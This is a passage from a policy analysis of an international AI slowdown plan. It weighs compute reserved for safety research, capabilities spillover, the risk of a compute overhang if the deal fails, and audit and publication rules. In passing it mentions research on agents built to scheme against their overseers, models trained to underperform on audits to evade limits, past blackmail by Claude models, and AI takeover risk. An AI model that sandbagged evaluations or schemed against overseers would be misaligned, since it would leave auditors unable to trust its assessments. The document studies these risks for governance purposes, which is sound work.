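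They also show why a regulator would struggle to classify projects one by one. Most research mixes safety and capabilities, and companies know far more than the regulator about what a result is worth to them. Ren and colleagues observe that work often counts as safety research simply because a safety team released it. A pause would give companies a further reason to stretch the label, since they would need it to get chips. This is why the AI Futures Project would rather require companies to publish the work than have officials classify it.

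### How much compute a discovery takes

A small compute allowance for safety research would be less worrying if algorithmic discoveries needed enormous experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

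Many of the 36 advances took little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine advances took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run, although some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The one that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, under 4% of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

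Barnett then found that capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have prevented only about half of the innovations. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would also have prevented only about half.

Safety projects use compute on the same scale as the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The experiment in which AI agents fixed ten alignment failures used roughly 10^21 FLOP for training, and half of the 36 innovations took no more than that. A company that passed off capabilities work as a safety project of this size could therefore make a real discovery. But the people behind the innovations were mostly looking for better ways to build models, and safety researchers usually are not, so the study is weak evidence of how much honest safety research would advance capabilities by accident.

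Barnett's figures also cover published successes but not the failed attempts before them, and often include only a first small test, without the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. They omit innovations from closed companies and later stages of training, and they count a minor improvement the same as the transformer. However, researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less compute. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the total required grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap could begin to slow progress.

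A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This may be compatible with Barnett's results, because a method can take little compute to find and still deliver most of its benefit in very large models. If so, an experiment on a small model could produce a method whose value nobody notices until a developer tries it in a frontier training run.

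### Five projects, from low spillover to high

The following ranking rests on reasoning about each project, since there are no measurements of s to go by.

| Project | Likely spillover | How it could help capabilities | Where experts would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a detector catches a finished model lying | Low | Developers could use the detector's output to train more accurate models | Whether a more reliable model counts as a more capable one |
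| Map the internal features of a large model | Low, with rare exceptions | Understanding how a model works could suggest a better design | How often such understanding leads to more efficient methods |
| Build an agent that schemes against its overseers | Low to medium | A realistic schemer has to be good at long, difficult tasks | Whether a weak agent with an added flaw is realistic enough |
| Train a strong model using a weaker supervisor's judgments | High | The method could teach models skills that people cannot grade | Whether this is safety research at all |
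| Build an AI system that can run any alignment experiment | Highest | It could run capabilities experiments too | Whether controls on access can keep it to safety work |

Anything that makes models more honest, like the work in the first row, also makes them more valuable, because unreliable answers are a major obstacle to using AI commercially. It does not necessarily make them better at AI research, and that effect matters more for a pause.

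In the 2023 discussion of RLHF, one commenter argued that a test model of a scheming agent resembles a dangerous future system only if its abilities come from similar sources, so building a good one means advancing capabilities. Teaching an existing model a hidden goal avoids most of that advance but makes the test less realistic. A regulator could reasonably allow this method widely and ask for a separate justification for building the more realistic models.

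Ren and colleagues are especially critical of research on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors. They argue that many of its methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers to questions, and that much of the work has drifted towards improving performance in mathematics. Defenders reply that people will need methods of this kind once they can no longer check an AI system's work themselves. Both can be right, since the research could contribute a lot to capabilities and still be worth doing.

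For this reason, s should not be the only criterion for choosing a project. A project that spills over twice as much as another is the better choice if it does five times as much for safety. One objection to this trade-off in a race is that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so researchers may run out of time if capabilities advance in the meantime, even if the ratio of safety benefit to spillover is high. The objection is weaker during a pause, because a better method does not have to lead to a more capable model until the parties raise the ceiling.

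### Does alignment require algorithmic progress?

In the discussion of Plan A, one of its authors wrote that researchers probably cannot solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress as a side effect. The case for this is strongest when a solution changes how developers build models. In the earlier example, a model with readable reasoning needs 10^26 FLOP and one with hidden reasoning needs 10^25. Research that cuts the first figure to 3 × 10^25 is algorithmic progress by definition, but it is spillover only if the improvement also applies to hidden reasoning. If it works only for readable reasoning, hidden reasoning still needs less compute and the research does not advance the frontier. If it helps both equally, the hidden method needs only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer who breaks the rules gains as much as one who follows them.

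Other parts of the problem do not seem to need more efficient algorithms. Detectors, audits and better tests show what a model is doing without reducing the compute needed to train it. Conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail in Claude models, and that result does not suggest that the models became more capable.

Theoretical work, which some researchers prefer, would avoid the spillover from experiments, but its ideas could still advance capabilities. A theory of how to build an AI with reliable goals might also help developers build one that learns faster.

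The modest claim that solving alignment would produce some capabilities progress is therefore probably true. A research programme broad enough to solve alignment would include many projects, and at least one would be likely to help capabilities. But "some" progress could mean a spillover rate of 0.01 or 0.5, so the claim cannot justify any particular amount of safety compute.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers who publish freely will find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, a risk that an average rate would not capture. The commenter wants legal restrictions on sharing such knowledge. Because Plan A adds chips, such an algorithm would have more compute to run on than it would today. Limiting the safety budget would make this discovery somewhat less likely, but the parties would also need to agree in advance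 on how to handle a dangerous result from an honest safety project.

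## How fast capabilities could grow if the agreement failed

Spillover adds to capabilities gradually while everyone keeps to the agreement, whereas a compute overhang adds nothing until somebody leaves, when its whole effect arrives at once. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, published the best-known estimate of that effect in July 2026. He accepts the basic logic of Plan A but fears that its chips would make a later race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) much faster than the race the plan prevents. He leans towards limiting hardware instead.

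### Davidson's calculation

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Progress in algorithms pauses around 2030, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson uses the growth rates in the group's supplement, which are 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033 and 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034. Three years at the higher rate multiply compute by a little over 100. One more year at that rate and six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude multiply it by about another 80, so by 2040 the world has roughly 10,000 times the compute it had in 2030.

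The other input is also the AI Futures Project's. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, this is the same as the rule

speed ∝ compute^0.7

Each tenfold increase makes the explosion 5 times as fast, so a 100-fold increase makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, which makes it 625 times as fast. Davidson rounds this to about 600.

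| Year the agreement fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2031 | about 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 2032 | about 25 | 10 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 2033 | about 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last row is sensitive to its inputs. If compute grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2034 instead of 0.2, an explosion in 2040 would take about 37 hours, and at 0.3 it would take about five hours. The exponent matters more. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2033 would take three months and one in 2040 would take 23 days.

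Capabilities could grow a great deal in a year, the period Davidson uses as an example. In an earlier model, Forethought assumed that fully automated research could make AI software 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before it reached its limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

The calculation also uses 2030 for comparison because that is when superintelligence arrives in the scenario if nobody acts. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2036, companies would have built many of the extra chips anyway, so the agreement would have caused only part of the increase in speed.

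### Steps that more chips cannot shorten

A year of progress in 14 hours is hard to believe, and several readers of Davidson's essay objected to the claim. Some research steps take a fixed time, such as an experiment that needs a week to run, and more chips don't shorten them. One critic pointed out that to fit a year into a day, the AI researchers would have to find a way round every such delay immediately, with no time to check that their solutions worked.

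In a training run, for example, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Adding chips speeds up each step only up to a point, because exchanging results between chips takes up a growing share of the time. Outside estimates of how long the largest runs take are usually three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. In an explosion 25 times as fast, a 100-day run would have to finish in four days, and at 625 times, in under four hours.

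Another critic argues that current models learn difficult new skills only through retraining, not from notes they make while working. If so, AI systems doing research might generate ideas a hundred times faster than people and still spend most of their time waiting for the next model.

The effect of such delays is easy to calculate. If a share f of the original year cannot be shortened and everything else runs k times as fast, the explosion lasts f + (1 − f)/k years. The shares below are illustrative:

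| Share of the year that chips cannot shorten | Length in 2033 (k = 25) | Length in 2040 (k = 625) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 20% | 85 days | 73 days |

Even a few percent rules out the 14-hour explosion. The figure for 2033 is less affected, and a month is still very little time for a government to understand what is happening and respond. AI researchers could also reduce the share, for instance by running experiments in parallel that people would have run one after another, or by learning what they can from small models that train quickly. The AI Futures Project's fivefold figure may already include some of the delays, in which case the table counts them twice.

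### Can research labour replace compute?

The rule for speed assumes that there would be an intelligence explosion to speed up. Whether one would happen on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

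A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, including the labour of AI systems. F combines K and L into a single quantity of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how progress so far affects further progress. If φ is above 1, each proportional improvement is easier to find than the last, and if it is below 1, each is harder. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

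F includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, many AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires φ + λ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could also have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In the square-root model used earlier, σ is exactly 1.

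To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. They got 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute, because researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

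The two results imply opposite answers, and the data are too weak to show which is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Work from 2026 has not settled how fast capabilities could grow. In July, two researchers at METR (2026) summarised a paper they had written with seven other economists. They did not find overwhelming evidence that data, training compute, inference compute or experiments would be a bottleneck, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable.

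σ matters less for the overhang than for the explosion itself. Chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so ten times as many chips provide ten times as much of both. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort then rises tenfold whatever σ is, and progress becomes 10^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.7, that is the AI Futures Project's factor of five. A shortage of compute may be preventing an explosion today, but a reserve 10,000 times as large would relieve that shortage. Progress would still slow as ideas became harder to find, but it would start much faster.

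This reasoning fails if only near-frontier experiments contribute to progress. If the stock of chips and the compute used to train frontier models both grew tenfold during the agreement, each near-frontier experiment would need ten times the compute. The larger stock would support no more of these experiments than before, and most of the speed-up would disappear. A defector could experiment on smaller models instead, but would learn less about the largest ones.

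### Methods that need scale, and better data

Some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, which is another reason to doubt an explosion on fixed hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines this reason using r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Companies probably measure efficiency while their training runs are also growing, which makes methods that depend on scale look better than they would on a fixed stock of chips.

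Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it with 2025 methods, so the efficiency gain is 3.3 times. If the company had trained the model with only 10^25 FLOP, the amount it used in 2025, the gain would have been 2.5 times.

Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but if r is just above 1, even a small correction could move it below 1. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3, so the correction in this example would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. The inputs to research are also hard to measure. For AI's contribution to research labour, METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold and twofold, from two reports that both urge great caution.

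Under Plan A, however, the stock of chips is not fixed. A defector could take methods that brought small gains in the permitted training runs and use them in much larger runs, where some would help far more. This dependence on scale makes an explosion less likely on today's chips, but it also makes a large reserve of chips more dangerous.

Better data may improve training efficiency more than better algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They trained each model with at most 10^19 FLOP, so the proportions could be different at the frontier. If the proportions are similar there, AI researchers would have to keep producing better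 training data to sustain an explosion. A large reserve of compute would help with that too, because AI systems can generate and filter data by inference.

### The pace of progress in 2026

Recent evidence on how fast a race might resume comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

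gw thinks that ordinary causes probably explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model from around March 2026 then brought two years of human research into use at once, and OpenAI followed it with a few quick increases in scale, using chips that it had not yet been able to exploit. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

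If gw is right, the jump is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it is a small real example of an overhang. Chips and methods accumulated while a problem held back pretraining, and progress was unusually fast once OpenAI solved it. If a pause failed after several years, developers would have much more of both to use.

The measurements may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

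Loss also misses a large part of progress. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, although later stages of training made the models far more useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not imply a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

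AI's performance inside companies suggests that capabilities would grow more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If research is that much messier than the benchmarks, an intelligence explosion on the chips of 2030 might take three years instead of one. In Davidson's calculation, an explosion in 2040 would then take 42 hours instead of 14, so tripling the time does not remove the problem.

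### Banned algorithms and new contenders

Plan A would let companies research new algorithms as long as they published them. A joint body of the participating countries would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Davidson points out in an essay for Forethought that these algorithms would create their own overhang, because anyone who left the deal could start using all of them almost immediately.

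Suppose the banned methods would together double efficiency every year. After ten years, they would multiply it by about 1,000. A defector with all the chips of 2040 would then have 10,000 times the chips of 2030 but ten million times the effective compute. The banned methods would probably speed up research less than an equal factor of extra chips, because they make frontier models and experiments more efficient by the same factor and so don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a defector could run. But they need no extra construction or electricity, and destroying a data centre does not remove them. Plan A aims to limit this overhang by slowing algorithmic progress.

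The number of actors able to start a fast explosion also grows. In Plan A, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China has 8% and all other countries have 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. With 10,000 times as many chips in the world as in 2030, China alone would have 2,500 times the compute that the United States had in 2030. Any company or country with a ten-thousandth of the world's chips would have as much compute as the whole world had then.

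Faster growth and more contenders make the agreement less stable. A government can wait for good evidence of a violation if a rival's intelligence explosion would take a year, but if it would take two weeks, inspectors who need a week to notice it leave only a week to respond. Davidson fears that a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that a country that suspects a rival of planning this will be tempted to act first.

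### How the harm depends on the original risk

A faster explosion is more dangerous because people have less time to test each new generation of AI systems, notice warning signs and stop. But the danger does not rise in proportion to the speed, because if a year is already too short to do these things properly, two weeks cannot be 25 times as bad.

Davidson illustrates this with two cases. In one, an intelligence explosion would be 99% likely to cause human extinction even without the extra chips, so making it a hundred times as fast can add at most one percentage point of risk. In the other, a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%. The reserve could then cause an explosion and add up to 90 percentage points of risk.

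The original risk also limits how much safety research can help. In the 10% case, even perfect research would remove only 10 percentage points. People who are very worried about AI therefore have less reason to fear the reserve, and potentially more to gain from it, than people who are moderately worried. The exception is people who think nobody can make the current kind of AI safe, since they expect little from the research.

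One Plan A author writes that if the deal broke down, the extra compute could easily leave the world at greater risk than if there had been no slowdown. The plan therefore includes arrangements for destroying data centres.

### When the reserve is worth its risk

The AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or weakening significantly within its first ten years. The figure comes from one Plan A author and is a judgment, since no comparable agreement has ever existed. The nuclear treaties mentioned earlier are only a loose guide, because some held for decades and others for only a few years.

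If the chance of failure is the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years means about 6.7% a year. An agreement that began in 2030 would have a 19% chance of failing by 2033 and a 31% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. Most failures would therefore happen after compute had grown 100-fold.

A failure is worse if the chips survive it. Let p be the chance that the agreement fails while the reserve is intact. Compared with the same pause without a reserve, the reserve lowers the overall risk if

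(1 − p) × risk removed > p × risk added

The risk removed is the benefit of the extra safety research. The risk added is the harm from a faster race, minus whatever good the research still does after the failure. Rearranging the condition gives the highest acceptable value of p:

p < risk removed / (risk removed + risk added)

Suppose that without the reserve, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the pause holds and 40% if it fails. If the pause holds, research with the reserve lowers the risk by 15 points, to 15%. If it fails, the extra chips raise the risk by 20 points, to 60%. The reserve is then worth having if p, the probability that the pause fails, is below 15/35, or 43%. The table adds Davidson's two cases. Every input except the 99% and the 10% is illustrative.

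| Risk if the pause fails and there is no reserve | Risk removed | Risk added | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 points | 0.5 points | 98% |
| 40% | 15 points | 20 points | 43% |
| 10% | 5 points | 30 points | 14% |

If the agreement has a 50% chance of failing and the chips always survive, p is 50%. The reserve is then clearly worthwhile in the top row but does more harm than good in the other two. In the middle row, its expected benefit is 7.5 points and its expected harm is 10 points.

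If the parties could destroy or disable the chips in half of all failures, p would fall to 25%. In the middle row, the benefit would then be 11.25 points and the harm 5. This slightly overstates the case for the reserve, because it counts the full benefit of the research even when the agreement fails and the chips are destroyed or disabled. Counting the benefit only when the agreement holds gives 7.5 points, which is still more than the harm. In the bottom row, the parties would have to destroy or disable the chips in more than 70% of failures for the benefit to exceed the harm.

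Estimates from a supporter, another of Plan A's authors, allow a rough check. This author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of strict compute limits with no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. If the reserve accounts for the whole difference between 95% and 50%, it adds 45 points when the agreement holds. If a failure returns the chance to 20%, the extra chips can lower it by at most those 20 points. The highest acceptable p is then 45/65, or 69%. But much of the 45 points presumably comes from good regulation rather than the chips. If the reserve accounts for only 10 of them, the limit falls to 33%.

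The condition also leaves out the possibility that the reserve makes failure more likely, as Davidson expects. Suppose that fear of a rival's sudden move raises the chance of failure from 40% to 50%. If a failed pause carries 10 points more risk than a successful one even without extra chips, this adds one more point of risk, which is small compared with the other terms. If a successful pause would leave a 5% risk and a failed one 90%, it adds 8.5 points. The higher chance of failure therefore matters most to people who think that a pause would work well if it held and that the world would be in great danger without one.

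## Reserving compute for safety work and publishing the results

In early August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a model for American law that would keep most chips running during a slowdown. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. No more than 5% could go to capabilities work, including training runs, experiments and AI systems that do capabilities research. A company could also meet the safety requirement by giving compute to nonprofits.

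### One million chips

For a hypothetical company with a million identical chips, the table compares the August proposal with two illustrative examples from the same group's November follow-up, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Use | Company without limits (example) | August proposal | November proposal (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 190,000 | 700,000 | 510,000 |
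| Filters against misuse | 40,000 | no separate share | 110,000 |
| Capabilities research | 660,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Safety and other research | 40,000 | 250,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

In the two examples, capabilities research includes the compute for customer requests that the company later trains on.

Under the August proposal, the 250,000 safety chips would also help capabilities. At the group's assumed spillover rate of 0.2, they would contribute as much as another 50,000 capabilities chips. The total is then equivalent to 100,000 capabilities chips, or 10% of the company's compute, which is less than a sixth of what the company without limits uses.

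Capabilities research would slow by a smaller factor. If people supply the labour and only the experiments need chips, research would run at 39% of its unrestricted pace under the square-root model. If AI systems supply the labour, they need chips too, and research would run at 27% of its unrestricted pace under the group's rule that speed rises with compute^0.7. With a spillover rate of 1, the figures would be 67% and 58%.

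Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The August shares amount to a cap of about 10%, so they would presumably delay it somewhat longer. Larsen and Dean doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement such as Plan A or Plan S.

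The AI Futures Project acknowledges that any fixed percentage adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. A slowdown is more useful late in an intelligence explosion, when progress is most dangerous and the AI systems available for safety research are most capable. The government could test models regularly and tighten the shares as the models improve.

It also matters which uses lose compute when safety research gains it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the extra safety compute comes from customers and the company uses much of it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version of the model. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers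 the probability by at most one more percentage point.

This seems to count against a proposal that takes most of its chips from capabilities research and gives more of them to customers than to safety. But the regulator in Gan's model must limit both what customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants a long delay. Gan also finds that fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities.

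### What auditors check

Outside auditors with roughly the access of trusted employees would enforce the shares. They would check that the chips assigned to customers really serve customers, that the company does not get training data back from them, and that the safety work is published. They or other outsiders would also test the company's internal models. A company might train its models to underperform on these tests to avoid tighter limits, so auditors could give a model a little extra training on research tasks and see whether hidden abilities appear. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh enough.

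In a longer version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the records that auditors would need. For each research job, the company would record who ran it, which chips, code and data it used, and how many hours it took. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

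Random sampling is good at detecting large violations. If a tenth of the compute reported as safety work goes to capabilities research, a random sample of 30 projects has about a 4% chance of missing it. If the share is one hundredth, the chance of missing it is 74% for a single report but less than one in a thousand over a year of reports. However, one hundredth of 250,000 chips can perform about 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, more than any of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study required. Reviewers also have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

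Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their accounts is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies that use chips outside the accounts or mislabel capabilities work. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it amounts to 60,000 chips in the example, more than the 5% the August proposal allows for capabilities research. Auditors could then confirm that a company had greatly reduced its capabilities research, but not that it had stayed within the limit.

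Other rules would need similar accounts of how compute is used. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could use unmonitored compute to break almost any rule, including a ban on certain training runs or models. The exception is a rule under which the chips are switched off.

### Why publication weakens the motive

The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from judging which projects count as safety research. A company that used its safety chips for capabilities research would have to publish the results, so it would pay the whole cost of the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public, and outsiders could also spot flagrant violations.

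Suppose a new training method costs $50 million in compute to discover and saves each of three companies $40 million. If the company that discovers it keeps it secret, it can train models more cheaply than its rivals, and that advantage could be worth far more than the $10 million it didn't recover. If it has to publish, its rivals save just as much, and it is left with a $10 million loss. But if the method saves each company $100 million, the discoverer gains $50 million even after publishing. A publication rule therefore gives companies little reason to look for modest improvements, but it may not deter them from looking for the large ones that matter most. It also deters the biggest company less, because that company has the most chips on which to use a better method.

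Publication does not prevent accidental spillover, and it spreads the spillover further. If three companies each have a million chips and each produces spillover worth 50,000 chips, publication gives each of them up to 150,000 chips' worth. Adding the 50,000 chips that each may openly use for capabilities brings the total to 200,000, or 20% of a company's compute. The real figure would be lower if the companies discovered the same things. The AI Futures Project's assumption of five percentage points of spillover may already allow for sharing, but if it does not, the 10% figure is too low.

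Foreign companies could also read the published results. Chinese developers already benefit from American algorithms, and a law that applied only in the United States would not slow them directly. The AI Futures Project therefore limits its domestic publication rule to safety research. It notes that the case for secrecy is weaker if Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

### Pilot, redactions and a rival scheme

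The AI Futures Project would start cautiously, reserving about 5% of compute for safety work, and keep that share while it adjusted the rules. It would raise the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Companies and the government could begin a pilot now, reserving 5% to 20%, to work out what companies should publish.

Full publication could make the research less useful. To test a frontier model for deception, researchers may need to run the company's real training code. If they had to publish that code, the company would probably restrict them to an older or simpler system, and the results might not apply to the frontier model.

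The proposal therefore allows some secrets. By default, companies would publish all their results and all their code, except code exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capabilities progress became public, since a company could otherwise profit from it in secret. They would still have to recognise capabilities progress in the withheld material, a task that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

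The group considers another scheme competitive with its own. Companies could keep the research internal, and auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate its spillover into capabilities. The government would adjust the required safety share based on the auditors' findings. Companies could then study their best models without revealing how those models work, but the auditors would have to judge every large project.

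A clear definition of capabilities research would help. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) calls for one that is simple enough for experts to agree on and hard for companies to evade by relabelling their work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through. Dean and Larsen are stricter still in principle, and count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition would have covered RLHF, and would cover much of today's work on supervising stronger models. Companies would have to do such work within the small capabilities share of their compute, where it would compete with projects that bring in more money.

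Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that take little compute as negligible. This makes audits manageable, and it is reasonable if most progress comes from large experiments. But many of the innovations Barnett studied took little compute, and rules about compute will not cover such discoveries, whether or not companies publish their safety research.

### Plan A's broader rule

Plan A's publication rule covers all AI research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says that companies would publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Plan A's term for this policy is total research transparency.

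An international agreement makes such openness more attractive, because the United States and China would both have to publish. Each country could regulate its own companies and see what the other was doing, so the two would not need a single global regulator with access to everyone's secrets. Outside researchers could use the published methods to test companies' safety claims. Smaller companies could also catch up with the frontier, since anyone with enough money and chips could use the methods to train a model. This wider access is meant to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the most capable AI, but it would also increase the number of actors who could join a race if the agreement failed.

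Publication also reduces the profit from new methods. Some motive to find them would remain, because many researchers enjoy the work and better AI increases the whole industry's revenue.

Safety research would lose some of its commercial reward as well. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $6 million to each of three companies. Together they would gain $18 million, but none has a reason to pay $10 million for a method it could copy from a rival for free. A government subsidy of a little over $4 million would make the project worthwhile for any one of them. One of the plan's authors proposes large subsidies for alignment research for this reason. Another option is a temporary patent that would let the developer of a safety technique deploy more capable models than its competitors. That would be a strong incentive, but it would reward safety work with faster capabilities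 progress.

The domestic proposal deals with free riding by requiring every company to use the reserved compute for safety work. But it only sets the amount, so a company could fill its quota with large, dull experiments, though publishing the results would at least expose this.

### How much would leak

Published algorithms would also reach covert projects, which develop AI on chips hidden from the agreement's inspectors. A Plan A author compared three levels of openness, assuming that half of capabilities progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project can copy leaked algorithms and data, and it can benefit from other people's training compute by stealing model weights.

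| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from auditors and researchers who work in isolation | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
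| Algorithmic security | An occasional yes-or-no signal | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Each total is the average of the two columns before it. For total transparency, for instance, the average of 67% and 10% is about 38%. The original table labels the algorithms column as the share "defended", but the totals are correct only if that column shows the share that leaks.

If, for example, methods improve 16-fold over two years and the share that leaks applies to the logarithm of that gain, a covert project would become 6.4 times as efficient under total transparency, 3.7 times under filtered transparency and 1.5 times under algorithmic security. The project would need less than a quarter as much compute to reach the same result under total transparency as under algorithmic security.

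All the estimates are one person's judgment. By these estimates, moving from filtered to total transparency leaks another 14 points of capabilities progress and gives the public another 50 points of safety-relevant information. The author thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile as long as algorithms improve slowly and covert projects stay small or easy to detect. Total transparency is a much worse choice if researchers find large algorithmic gains, because they cannot take back a published method.

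### Who decides which methods companies may use

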